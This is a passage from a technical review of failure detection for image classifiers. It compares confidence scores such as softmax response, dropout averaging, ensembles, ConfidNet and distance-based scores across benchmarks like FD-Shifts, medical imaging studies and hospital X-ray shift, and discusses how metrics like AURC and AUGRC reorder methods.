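*ShiftGuard* (November 2026) got a worse result from a similar idea. The study used a ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and measured the distance from an input's features to the average for correctly classified examples of the predicted class. It then fitted a logistic regression to predict the probability of an error from several scores.

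| Score | Failure AUROC | AURC | Errors among the 5,000 most confident | Errors among the 9,000 most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 92.3% | 0.0086 | 8 | 283 |
| Distance | 82.2% | 0.0185 | 48 | 461 |
| Softmax response and entropy | 92.4% | 0.0086 | 8 | 282 |
| All three | 88.1% | 0.0136 | 34 | 286 |

Adding the distance made the score worse among the most confident predictions but did almost no harm at 90% coverage. It also made an error rate harder to guarantee. For a target of 5%, 250 labelled images were enough to certify a threshold for softmax response, but not for the distance or the three-way combination. With 1,000 images, softmax response accepted 84.8% of the test photographs and the combination accepted 80.6%.

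In both studies, a distance alone ranked errors worse than softmax response. Their results are also consistent with a distance adding little for small image classifiers. When Shin and Kim tried CANARY on two networks for CIFAR-100, the distance alone had a failure AUROC of only 55% to 57% on corrupted photographs, and the combination gained less than half a percentage point.

They differ on whether adding a distance does harm, probably largely because they combine the scores differently. The logistic regression could have kept the AUROC of 92.4% by giving the distance a weight of zero, but it didn't because it is fitted to produce good probabilities, not a good ranking. As probabilities, the two combinations were about equally good, with Brier scores of 0.0533 and 0.0535. CANARY instead chooses its weight by failure AUROC.

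The scale of the scores may matter too. Softmax response in *ShiftGuard* had an average of 0.981 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 was only about an eighth of a standard deviation. An ordinary variation in distance could reverse the order of two such inputs. CANARY uses percentiles, which spread out these crowded scores. *ShiftGuard* suggests a similar explanation but does not test it. Because its experiment used only one training run, a simple distance and unshifted photographs, it is weak evidence against a combination like CANARY, though it is good evidence against adding a distance carelessly.

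### Concepts instead of distances

Vision-language models, which match images with text, also provide information beyond the class scores. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) describes each class with several visual concepts, such as "humps on back" for a camel. Its method, ORCA, ranks the concepts from all classes by how well they match an image. With ten concepts per class, if eight of the ten best matches belong to "camel", the simplest version predicts "camel" with a confidence of 0.8. Another version gives higher-ranked concepts more weight.

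The fairest baseline for ORCA is softmax response on class scores that average the same concepts. On ImageNet, with the model CLIP and a ViT-B/32 network, the weighted version of ORCA had a failure AUROC of 80.9% and this baseline had 80.8%, both with 63.2% accuracy. Softmax response with plain class names had an AUROC of 79.4%, so most of ORCA's advantage over it came from using concepts to classify the images, and the new confidence score added only 0.1 points. On CIFAR-10, ORCA was slightly worse than the concept baseline, at 89.0% against 89.3%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images that the model classified correctly only about half the time, ORCA was better, at 77.6% against 73.9%. But it also changed the predictions there, and softmax response with plain class names had an AUROC of 76.4%, at a lower accuracy of 41.1%.

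## What the benchmarks found across datasets

Many of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method, whose authors chose the datasets, the network and how much to tune the baseline. A benchmark compares many scores on many datasets under one set of rules. Three large benchmarks published between 2022 and 2024 all found softmax response hard to beat. Their results seem to conflict on whether averaging several networks or passes helps, but much of the conflict comes from differences in what they measured.

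### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues had no score of their own to promote. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, trains classifiers on six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), animal photographs from camera traps (iWildCam), tissue slides (CAMELYON) and ImageNet photographs grouped into broad categories (BREEDS). It uses two types of network, small convolutional networks and vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. Besides ordinary test data, it includes four kinds of shift:

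- Sub-class shift: the class is known but the variety is new, such as a species of ape that was missing from the training photographs of apes.
- Corruption: blur, noise and similar damage, of 15 types and five strengths.
- Related new classes: for example, CIFAR-10 photographs given to a CIFAR-100 classifier.
- Unrelated new classes: for example, house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

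The classifier can still be right under the first two kinds of shift, but every prediction on a foreign image is wrong under the last two. When testing those two, Jaeger and colleagues left out the ordinary images that the classifier got wrong, so the result depends only on how well a confidence score separates foreign images from correctly classified ordinary ones.

The table gives the AURC for the convolutional networks on one example of each kind. "Dropout" is the softmax response averaged over 50 passes. Deep Gamblers appears twice, once with its learned abstention score and once with the dropout-averaged softmax response of the same kind of network.

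| Score | Ordinary (CIFAR-100) | Sub-class shift (CIFAR-100) | Corruption (CIFAR-10) | Related classes (CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10) | Unrelated classes (CIFAR-100 → TinyImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.070 | 0.230 | 0.093 | 0.312 | 0.321 |
| Dropout | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.081 | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| ConfidNet | 0.073 | 0.232 | 0.089 | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Deep Gamblers, learned score | 0.090 | 0.376 | 0.089 | 0.325 | 0.291 |
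| Deep Gamblers, softmax with dropout | 0.066 | 0.216 | 0.082 | 0.311 | 0.327 |
| Maximum logit | 0.088 | 0.233 | 0.094 | 0.318 | 0.270 |

The values in the last two columns are high because every foreign image counts as an error. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and about 7,300 correctly classified CIFAR-100 images, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.21.

Averaged softmax scores lead in the first four columns, and the maximum logit leads only in the last. Jaeger and colleagues found much the same across the whole benchmark. No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines over a realistic range of failures, although logit and distance scores did best on images clearly unlike the training data. That advantage is narrow. For example, the Mahalanobis score, which they tested only on vision transformers, lowered the AURC from 0.147 to 0.124 for house-number classifiers given digits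 they had never been trained on, but raised it from 0.086 to 0.188 on ordinary camera-trap photographs.

The performance of the learned scores varied just as much across datasets. On ordinary tissue slides, ConfidNet lowered the AURC from 0.0101 to 0.0050, and the Deep Gamblers score lowered it to 0.0041. On ordinary camera-trap photographs, ConfidNet had an AURC of 0.143 and Deep Gamblers 0.101, both worse than the 0.062 for softmax response.

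### Two softmax baselines

The conclusion that nothing beats "the softmax baselines" refers to two methods, plain softmax response and dropout-averaged softmax response. Which of the two works better depends on the network.

| Test data | Convolutional network, plain → dropout | Vision transformer, plain → dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.070 → 0.067 | 0.0142 → 0.0137 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.093 → 0.081 | 0.010 → 0.018 |
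| Camera traps, ordinary | 0.062 → 0.053 | 0.086 → 0.113 |
| Camera traps, shifted | 0.070 → 0.066 | 0.071 → 0.145 |
| Tissue slides, shifted | 0.143 → 0.151 | 0.063 → 0.304 |

With convolutional networks, dropout lowered the AURC on all six ordinary test sets, by between 2% and 31%. With vision transformers, it helped on five of the six but raised the AURC under all four sub-class shifts, almost fivefold on the tissue slides. Turkoglu and colleagues' fine-tuned vision transformers also lost accuracy when dropout stayed on at test time. Dropout is therefore a risk for someone who uses a pretrained transformer and expects the data to change.

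In FD-Shifts, Jaeger and colleagues also concluded that two kinds of uncertainty, gaps in the model's knowledge and noise in the data, could not be told apart by how well the corresponding scores performed. Mutual information supposedly measures the first and expected entropy only the second, so mutual information should do well on new classes. But for convolutional networks trained on camera-trap photographs, it did worse than expected entropy on unseen animals, with an AURC of 0.218 compared with 0.175.

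The benchmark tests dropout but no deep ensembles, so it can't show whether several separately trained networks would beat softmax response. It tests ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers only on the convolutional networks, which were small even for their time. It computes softmax response in 64-bit precision, which avoids the rounding errors that worsen this baseline's results on vision transformers.

### Nine scores on medical images

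Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, did include deep ensembles. They compared nine scores on six datasets: microscope images of colon tissue and of kidney cells, CT slices of abdominal organs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. The scores were softmax response, DOCTOR, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of three networks, the trust score, ConfidNet and three methods not yet described here:

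- The Laplace approximation treats the trained weights as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution and works out its width from how sharply the training loss curves around them.
- SWAG fits a similar distribution to the weights the network passes through late in training, then averages the outputs of several networks drawn from it.
- DUQ trains a network without a softmax output and measures the distance from an input's features to the centre of each class.

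The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Softmax response and DOCTOR need nothing beyond the trained network. The Laplace approximation needs one extra fitting step, and dropout needs extra passes at test time. ConfidNet and the trust score need both a fitting step and extra computation for every input. Ensembles and SWAG need more computation during both training and use.

None of the methods consistently beat softmax response across the six datasets. Bernhardt and colleagues got the same result with two other network architectures, though they left out SWAG, ConfidNet and DUQ because of the computation those methods require. The trust score did well on some datasets but clearly worse than softmax response on the kidney cells and chest X-rays. The classes in those two datasets also overlapped more in the network's feature space, which makes the trust score less informative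 because it is a ratio of distances to classes.

Some earlier studies compared Monte Carlo dropout with softmax response from a network trained without dropout, so any difference could have come from the training. Bernhardt and colleagues trained every network with dropout and varied only whether it stayed on at test time. Averaging ten passes with dropout on left classification performance almost unchanged. On the CT slices, for example, accuracy was 90.2% either way.

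They judged the scores by failure AUROC and by the share of errors a user would miss when wrongly rejecting 20% of the correct predictions. They avoided risk-coverage metrics on purpose, because an ensemble can do better on those simply by making fewer errors. The ensembles did make better predictions on all six datasets:

| Dataset | Measure | One network | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices | Accuracy | 90.2% | 92.1% |
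| Colon tissue | Accuracy | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Kidney cells | Accuracy | 66.3% | 68.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | Accuracy | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| Chest X-rays | Classification AUROC | 0.871 | 0.877 |
| Retina photographs | Classification AUROC | 0.899 | 0.918 |

The benchmark shows that a three-network ensemble doesn't reliably rank its own errors better than a single network ranks its own, but a hospital also cares that the ensemble makes fewer errors.

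The results are noisy for some datasets. The breast ultrasound test set has about 156 images, and one network misclassifies about 40 of them. Each result also comes from five ensembles of three networks, all drawn from the same five networks, so any two ensembles share at least one member. The spread between the ensembles therefore understates how much results might differ with a fresh set of networks. The DUQ results are not very informative on two datasets because its classifiers never learned the task well. On breast ultrasound, for example, DUQ was only 56.1% accurate.

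### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Pugnana and colleagues ran the broadest of the three benchmarks, comparing 18 methods across 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones, where each input is a row of values such as a loan applicant's income and age. Three of the methods come from earlier work by two of the team, Pugnana and Ruggieri. The others include softmax response, Deep Gamblers, SelectiveNet, self-adaptive training, ConfidNet and two scores from an ensemble of ten networks.

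The first ensemble score is the entropy of the networks' outputs. The second, as the formula is written, averages each member's largest probability, even if the members favour different classes. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.15 for class 1, the largest probabilities are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.85, so this score is 0.94. The averaged response defined earlier is only 0.71, because it includes the third member's 0.15 for class 1. A benchmark result for one of these two averages may not hold for the other.

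The researchers compared the methods on five criteria, starting with the error rate among accepted predictions. To make datasets of different difficulty comparable, they divided each error rate by the error rate of always predicting the most common class. A relative error of 0.2 means the classifier makes a fifth as many mistakes on the accepted inputs as always predicting that class would.

| Task | Target coverage | Softmax response | Ensemble, averaged softmax response |
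|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 99% | 0.488 | 0.485 |
| Two classes | 70% | 0.363 | 0.365 |
| More than two classes | 99% | 0.197 | 0.182 |
| More than two classes | 70% | 0.127 | 0.117 |

These were the two best methods on both kinds of task. Regression-based error prediction was one of the weakest. On the tasks with more than two classes, its relative error was 0.256 at both 99% and 70% coverage, so rejecting 30% of the inputs instead of 1% did not reduce the error.

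The averaged ensemble score had the best average rank at every coverage, but 8 to 14 methods were statistically tied for the top. Softmax response was never significantly worse than the leaders. The same ensemble's entropy score, Deep Gamblers, SelectiveNet and ConfidNet were each significantly worse at least once.

A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. The test uses ranks, so it ignores the size of the differences. It also corrects for comparing every pair of methods, and 18 methods make 153 pairs. A small but consistent advantage of one method over another can therefore easily fail to reach significance.

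On the other four criteria, the order changes:

- Coverage: when the user sets a threshold on held-out data, the coverage on test data should match the target. Nearly all methods came within five percentage points.
- Balance between classes: on seven datasets where one of two classes was rare, most methods rejected the rare class disproportionately. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 had reduced its share among accepted inputs to less than half its normal share. Only two methods designed for this problem kept the balance.
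- A target error rate: with Geifman and El-Yaniv's guaranteed-risk method and the strictest target, the averaged ensemble score accepted 48% of inputs on average. It came second to a method that computes softmax response by cross-validation, which accepted 56%.
- Foreign inputs: given images of pure random noise, every method accepted some. Averaged over the coverage targets, the entropy score accepted 22% and the averaged softmax score 35%, which were the two lowest figures.

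Of the two ensemble scores, the entropy score is better at rejecting noise but worse at ranking ordinary mistakes, even though both come from the same ten networks. On the third criterion, with the strictest target, the worst method's error rate was on average about three times the guaranteed limit.

Pugnana and colleagues gave up some depth for breadth, using one architecture per dataset and training on a single split of the data. They measured chance variation by resampling the test set, which doesn't show how much the results would change if the networks were retrained. On tabular data, decision-tree methods often beat neural networks, so the best deep network may not be the best available classifier.

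### How often averaging beats one network

The three benchmarks can be compared on how often averaging beats a single network's softmax response, by how much, and with how much extra computation.

| Benchmark | What it averages | Result against one network's softmax response | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | Dropout passes | Lower AURC on 11 of 12 ordinary tests; higher on all four sub-class shifts with vision transformers | 50 |
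| Bernhardt and colleagues | Three networks | No consistent gain in failure AUROC; better predictions on all six datasets | 3 |
| Pugnana and colleagues | Ten networks | Best average rank; about 8% fewer accepted errors with more than two classes, no real difference with two; never significant | 10 |

A deep ensemble can make fewer errors without improving failure AUROC, which could explain why two benchmarks seem to disagree about its value. In Pugnana and colleagues' averages for more than two classes, the ensemble's error is 7.6% lower at 99% coverage and 7.9% lower at 70%. Near full coverage, the confidence score hardly matters, so the first figure mostly reflects better predictions. If the ensemble corrected only borderline mistakes, its lead would shrink at 70% coverage, because softmax response would have rejected those mistakes anyway. Instead, the lead holds steady, as it would if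 the ensemble removed about the same share of errors at every level of confidence. The remaining errors would then have the same distribution of scores as before, so failure AUROC would not change and Bernhardt and colleagues would find no gain.

The number of classes probably matters too. Rabanser and Papernot's clearest gains from ensembles came on tasks with 100 and 196 classes. Bernhardt and colleagues' tasks have between two and 11 classes, and Pugnana and colleagues found no benefit from ensembles with two classes. With more classes, separately trained networks have more ways to make different mistakes, so averaging their predictions can cancel out more of them. The studies also differ in their networks and metrics, so this evidence is only suggestive.

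Differences in training may explain why the benchmarks disagree about dropout. In FD-Shifts, Jaeger and colleagues noticed that training with dropout had made the classifiers more accurate. Bernhardt and colleagues trained every network with dropout and found that leaving it on at test time added no consistent benefit. Training with dropout and then running a single pass with it off may therefore achieve some of the gain seen in FD-Shifts.

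For a task with many classes, an ensemble of ten networks should reduce 100 accepted errors to about 92, but it takes ten times the training and ten times the computation per input. That may be worthwhile for a medical test with few inputs and serious mistakes. These benchmarks give little reason to use an ensemble for a two-class task.

### Shifts, networks and training methods

The largest recent comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (February 2026 version), builds on the FD-Shifts code but includes many newer scores. It uses a convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. It sorts foreign datasets into near, middle and far by how much they differ from the training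 data according to the vision-language model CLIP. As a result, TinyImageNet, which FD-Shifts treated as an unrelated dataset for a CIFAR-100 classifier, is classed as near.

For ordinary mistakes, the old result holds. On both networks, softmax response and a generalized form of entropy were among the best scores, ahead of the specialized detectors. For foreign images, the best scores depended on the network:

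| Test data | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | Softmax response, generalized entropy | Softmax response, generalized entropy |
| Near foreign images | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| Middle and far foreign images | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

NNGuide combines the energy score with similarity to training examples, and CTM compares an input's features with those typical of each class. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient computed from the network's output. Kernel PCA error measures the part of an input's features that the main patterns of variation in the training data cannot reproduce.

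The study attributes the difference to neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in training. The features of each class bunch tightly around their average, and the class averages spread out at equal angles. In a network close to this state, an ordinary input lies near one class average and a foreign one tends to fall between the averages, so scores based on typical class features work well. The convolutional network came close to this pattern on TinyImageNet, where CTM did particularly well. The fine-tuned vision transformer kept more of the structure from its pretraining and was further from collapse. The explanation fits the results, but with only two networks, it is hard to separate the effect of collapse from that of architecture, pretraining or size.

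The study also compares the best result without dropout to the best result with it, on ordinary test data:

| Training data | Classes | Best AUGRC without dropout | Best AUGRC with dropout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.0039 | 0.0045 | +16% |
| CIFAR-100, broader classes | 20 | 0.1457 | 0.1446 | −1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0544 | 0.0526 | −3% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.0971 | 0.0914 | −6% |

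The benefit from dropout grows with the number of classes. The number of classes seems to explain this better than task difficulty does, because the 20-class task has by far the worst AUGRC but shows almost no benefit. The evidence is thin, though. Each entry is the best of many combinations of score and training method, so the two columns may compare differently trained networks, and a difference of 1% could easily be chance. FD-Shifts had also found a small benefit from dropout on CIFAR-10 when it compared softmax response with its averaged version.

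Results may again differ for medical images. According to *A Systematic Analysis*, the 2025 benchmark OpenMIBOOD tested 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 medical datasets. Scores based on features beat those based on class probabilities in most scenarios, but some scores that had done well on everyday photographs became unreliable. OpenMIBOOD tested how well detectors spot foreign inputs, so it doesn't conflict with Bernhardt and colleagues' results on ordinary mistakes.

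### Does a stable prediction mean a correct one?

Another approach is to change the image slightly and check whether the predicted class stays the same. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this on three datasets of everyday photographs and one of retinal scans. They applied six mild changes to each image: a small rotation, more brightness, more contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same and the average change in the top probability.

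The score was worse than softmax response for every family of networks. The table gives the average failure AUROC for four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers trained only a new final layer for each network.

| Score | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.876 |
| Logit margin | 0.874 |
| Negative entropy | 0.870 |
| Consistency score | 0.819 |
| Maximum logit | 0.804 |
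| Share of unchanged predictions | 0.700 |

A short derivation explains why consistency adds so little. Suppose a change lowers the top logit by $a$ and raises a rival's by $b$. The predicted class can change only if $a + b$ is at least the logit margin $z_1 - z_2$. Since $a + b \le \sqrt2\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, a changed prediction requires

$$z_1 - z_2 \le \sqrt2\,\lVert \Delta \rVert,$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the overall distance by which the logits move. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the margin is 2, so the logits must move by at least 1.41. Whether a prediction survives thus depends on the margin, which one ordinary pass already provides, and on how far the logits move. Consistency can add information only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. In the experiments, they hardly did. Among predictions with similar margins, the distance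 separated wrong from right with an AUROC of only 0.515.

Consistency did help when the confidence itself was distorted. It beat the logit margin on photographs with added noise. It was also better at separating ordinary images from images altered to fool the network, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.37 for softmax response. Softmax response was higher on the altered images than on the ordinary ones.

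Averaging confidence over altered images worked better than counting changed predictions. For 14 networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image had a failure AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for softmax response. For another 13 networks, pretrained on ImageNet with only the final layer retrained, both scores had an AUROC of 0.865. Kalita and Singh also tried ensembles of five final layers on shared features, but these had a failure AUROC of 0.854, barely above the 0.851 for a single layer. Such an ensemble is a poor substitute for a deep ensemble because its members use the same features and differ only in the final layer, which limits how much their mistakes can differ.

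### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

Benchmarks usually simulate shift by corrupting images or swapping datasets. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, studied real shift between hospitals. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on more than 300,000 decisions per network.

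An X-ray can show several conditions at once, so the networks make a separate yes-or-no decision for each of 12 findings, such as fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart. Each finding has its own threshold, and the natural confidence score is the logit's distance from that threshold. The researchers compared this score with two alternatives. One was the agreement between the network's outputs for an image and its mirror image. The other used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, and measured how concentrated the highlighted areas were on the chest.

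Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false alarms, depending on the network and site. The distance from the threshold was the best single score for detecting them in five of six combinations of network and site, but its failure AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.69, far below the 0.85 to 0.9 common on photographs. One reason is that this analysis covers only positive decisions, so it leaves out the many easy cases in which a healthy patient gets a confident "no". The labels at the training hospital also came from automatic reading of reports, so some apparent false alarms there were probably correct findings. Even so, keeping only the more confident half of the reported findings lowered the convolutional network's false-alarm rate in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%.

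The saliency maps added almost nothing to a combined score calibrated at the training hospital. They never raised its failure AUROC by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals, and they made the score worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. A more concentrated map was a slight sign of error at the training hospital but a sign of a correct decision in Hanoi, so the combined score weighted it in the wrong direction there.

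Thresholds were an even bigger problem than ranking. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked patients with pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung tissue) well above patients without it, with a classification AUROC of 0.83. But with the original threshold, it detected only 0.8% of the cases, down from 42.4% at the training hospital, and the vision transformer detected none. A benchmark that reports only AUROC or AURC can't show this, because those metrics summarize performance across all thresholds, not at the one a hospital would carry over. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on a local sample before use.

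### Combinations no benchmark has tested

No single comparison includes all the methods that now look most promising. Cattelan and Silva's logit normalization greatly improved the confidence rankings of some networks without retraining, but neither the three large benchmarks nor the 2026 comparisons include it. The obvious missing experiment is to take several modern networks, including some trained with label smoothing, and compare an ensemble of each with a single copy whose logits are normalized. If normalization gave the single copy most of the ensemble's advantage, it would avoid training and running the extra networks.

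A second gap in the evidence concerns ensembles of large pretrained networks. Rabanser and Papernot's ensembles used convolutional networks. Turkoglu and colleagues built ensembles of vision transformers but did not compare them with a single network in their rejection test. Members that start from the same pretrained weights may also disagree less than networks trained from scratch, so the 8% average from Pugnana and colleagues may not apply to these ensembles.

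Newer feature-based scores have the opposite problem, since researchers have tested them on recent networks but not against ensembles. Shin and Kim tested CANARY on two newer architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin, but their comparison doesn't show whether CANARY would still add anything to an ensemble's averaged response. GradNorm and kernel PCA error did well on foreign images in *A Systematic Analysis*, which didn't test them on corrupted photographs or new varieties of known classes. FD-Shifts found that detectors of foreign images lose their advantage on those two kinds of shift.

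## How the choice of metric reorders methods on real data

On the FD-Shifts benchmark, the best method often depends on the metric. Published rankings can reverse when the metric changes, sometimes because one method makes the classifier more accurate, sometimes because a few very confident errors decide the result, and sometimes because the researchers also used the metric to choose which networks to compare.

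### ConfidNet against dropout

Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet, which trains a second network to estimate confidence, with softmax response averaged over 50 dropout passes. ConfidNet had the higher failure AUROC on both CIFAR-10 (94.2% against 94.1%) and CIFAR-100 (88.9% against 87.5%). But dropout had the lower, and therefore better, AURC on both CIFAR-10 (0.00523 against 0.00532) and CIFAR-100 (0.0670 against 0.0727). The gaps on CIFAR-10 are too small to mean much, so CIFAR-100 is the better example.

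The table adds two networks that use plain softmax response. The excess AURC follows from the accuracy and AURC in each row.

| System on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with dropout, one pass, softmax response | 73.3% | 87.3% | 0.0774 | 0.0380 |
| Trained with dropout, one pass, ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 0.0727 | 0.0334 |
| Trained without dropout, one pass, softmax response | 75.1% | 87.4% | 0.0702 | 0.0362 |
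| Trained with dropout, 50 passes, averaged softmax response | 75.5% | 87.5% | 0.0670 | 0.0342 |

ConfidNet ranks errors best, with the lowest excess AURC and a clear improvement on softmax response at the same accuracy. But the averaged dropout passes are 2.2 percentage points more accurate on the photographs, which outweighs ConfidNet's better ranking.

AUGRC ranks the two methods in the same order as AURC here, at 0.0575 for ConfidNet and 0.0531 for dropout, and its relation to failure AUROC lets us separate the effects of ranking and accuracy. One part of AUGRC, $\frac12(1-acc)^2$, remains even with a perfect ranking, and the rest comes from errors in the ranking. The first part is about 0.0356 for ConfidNet and 0.0300 for dropout, and the second is about 0.0217 and 0.0231. Relative to dropout, ConfidNet gains 0.0014 from ranking but loses 0.0056 from accuracy. It would have needed a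 failure AUROC of about 91.1% to match dropout. Around these values, one percentage point of accuracy changes AUGRC as much as about 1.7 points of failure AUROC.

The higher accuracy seems to come from averaging multiple passes, although Jaeger and colleagues attribute it to the effect of dropout on training. In their tables, ConfidNet's classifier, which was trained with dropout and run with a single pass, was less accurate than a network trained without dropout. On CIFAR-100, then, a user can't get the higher accuracy by training with dropout and running one pass.

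The same reversal occurs on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, where ConfidNet had a better failure AUROC (84.6% against 82.1%) but a worse AURC (0.290 against 0.269). Across ordinary and corrupted versions of both datasets, ConfidNet ranked first of 12 scores by failure AUROC and between fourth and eighth by AURC. ConfidNet is worth considering when the classifier can't be changed. When it can, averaging would lead to fewer accepted errors if 50 passes per input are feasible. If they aren't, training without dropout and using softmax response would also lead to fewer accepted errors than ConfidNet.

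### The AUGRC re-ranking of FD-Shifts

Traub and colleagues applied both AURC and AUGRC to 13 confidence scores on the six FD-Shifts datasets. To check that chance variation in the test data did not cause the differences, they proceeded as follows:

1. Draw 500 bootstrap samples from each test set. A bootstrap sample has the same size as the test set, but some images appear several times and others not at all.
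2. Compute the metric for every score on each sample, averaged over several training runs (five for most datasets, two for BREEDS and ten for the tissue slides).
3. Rank the 13 scores within each sample, then order them by average rank.
4. For each pair of scores, use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one does better across the samples. A Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive among the pairs at 5%.

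The top three methods changed with the metric on five of the six datasets. The order was stable under each metric separately, and Traub and colleagues attribute the changes to the difference between the metrics.

The significance tests are weaker evidence than they look, because drawing more samples from the same images adds no new data. If one score beats another in 60% of 500 samples, the difference will be statistically significant even after the correction, but it is a poor basis for predicting which score would do better on new images. Traub and colleagues found that the average ranks and the significance test gave opposite orders for some neighbouring scores, and they advise against choosing a single best score from the ranking alone.

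Another complication is that the researchers used each metric twice. They first used it on validation data to choose the training settings, namely the payoff for Deep Gamblers and whether to train with dropout, and then used it on the test data to rank the results. The two rankings therefore sometimes compare different networks. An appendix repeats the comparison on the original test sets with the same settings for both metrics. These are some of the larger changes, each given as rank by AURC → rank by AUGRC:

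| Test data | Score | Settings chosen separately | Same settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, shifted | Entropy of a Deep Gamblers network | 4 → 10 | 10 → 10 |
| BREEDS, ordinary | Entropy of a Deep Gamblers network | 7 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| BREEDS, ordinary | Dropout-averaged softmax response | 3 → 7 | 4 → 7 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Learned Deep Gamblers score | 8 → 3 | 8 → 3 |
| House numbers, ordinary | Dropout-averaged softmax response | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 |

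The fall from fourth to tenth place on the camera traps came from model selection, not from how AUGRC scores a ranking. Selecting by AURC gave a network with a payoff of 6 and no dropout, while selecting by AUGRC gave one with a payoff of 15 and dropout. The network selected by AUGRC came tenth on the shifted photographs by either metric. Both selections used only 1,000 validation photographs.

With the same settings, the same three scores rank highest under both metrics on four of the six ordinary test sets, all but CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. On the house numbers, the four scores that reach the top three under either metric have AUGRCs between 0.00338 and 0.00341. Ranks also exaggerate the change for dropout on BREEDS, where the AUGRC was 0.00686 in fourth place and 0.00689 in seventh.

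The main conclusions from FD-Shifts still hold under the new metric. No score consistently beats plain softmax response across the tests, and averaging over dropout passes improves softmax response in most of them.

### Four confident errors on CIFAR-10

The rise of the learned Deep Gamblers score on CIFAR-10 is more clearly due to the choice of metric. Traub and colleagues plot an example in which Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a higher failure AUROC than the entropy of the dropout-averaged output, but a worse AURC.

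Deep Gamblers made 446 errors, four of which were among the most confident 27% of its predictions. Each of the four produced a visible peak in the risk-coverage curve. The researchers inspected the most confident errors of both methods and found ambiguous or mislabelled photographs.

On the test set of 9,000 photographs, an error ranked as the most confident prediction adds about 0.0011 to AURC, a fifth of the 0.0054 that Deep Gamblers averaged in the original benchmark. The same error adds 0.0001 to AUGRC, or about 2.5% of Deep Gamblers' AUGRC. If the label is wrong, AURC gives its largest penalty to a correct prediction.

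The averages over five training runs are less clear-cut than this example. In Jaeger and colleagues' tables, Deep Gamblers is more accurate than dropout entropy (95.0% against 94.5%) but has a slightly lower failure AUROC (93.4% against 93.7%). Its AURC is slightly better (0.00539 against 0.00543), whereas Traub and colleagues rank it eighth and dropout entropy fifth. The two papers use the same benchmark, so the AURCs of these methods are probably too close to rank.

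Anyone who reports AURC can easily guard against this problem by looking at the few most confident errors, which here would have meant checking four photographs.

### Two thresholds for mistakes and foreign inputs

The comparisons so far use one score and one threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes two of each. The user accepts a prediction only if one score indicates that the input is not foreign and the other indicates that the prediction is right.

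They test this on a mixture of ordinary and foreign images. Coverage is the share of ordinary images that the user accepts, and every accepted foreign image counts as an error. Suppose a user accepts 60 of 100 ordinary images and five foreign ones, and the classifier mislabels three of the 60. Coverage is 60%, and selective risk is (3 + 5)/65, or 12.3%.

Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage. The new metric, DS-AURC (for "double scoring"), takes the lowest risk any pair achieves at each coverage, then averages over all coverages. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The foreign images are very unlike its training data. The last column pairs each score with softmax response.

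| Score | AURC when used alone | DS-AURC with softmax response |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| ReAct | 0.336 | 0.331 |
| ViM | 0.359 | 0.321 |
| Gram | 0.549 | 0.313 |

ReAct and Gram are scores for detecting foreign inputs. Of 19 scores, ReAct was best when used alone but only fourth when paired with softmax response, while Gram went from worst to best. A score that is useless for ranking ordinary mistakes can still work well in a pair, because softmax response ranks the mistakes and the other score detects foreign images that softmax response misses. When the foreign images resembled the training data, a second score helped much less. The best pair had a DS-AURC of 0.196, against 0.202 for softmax response alone.

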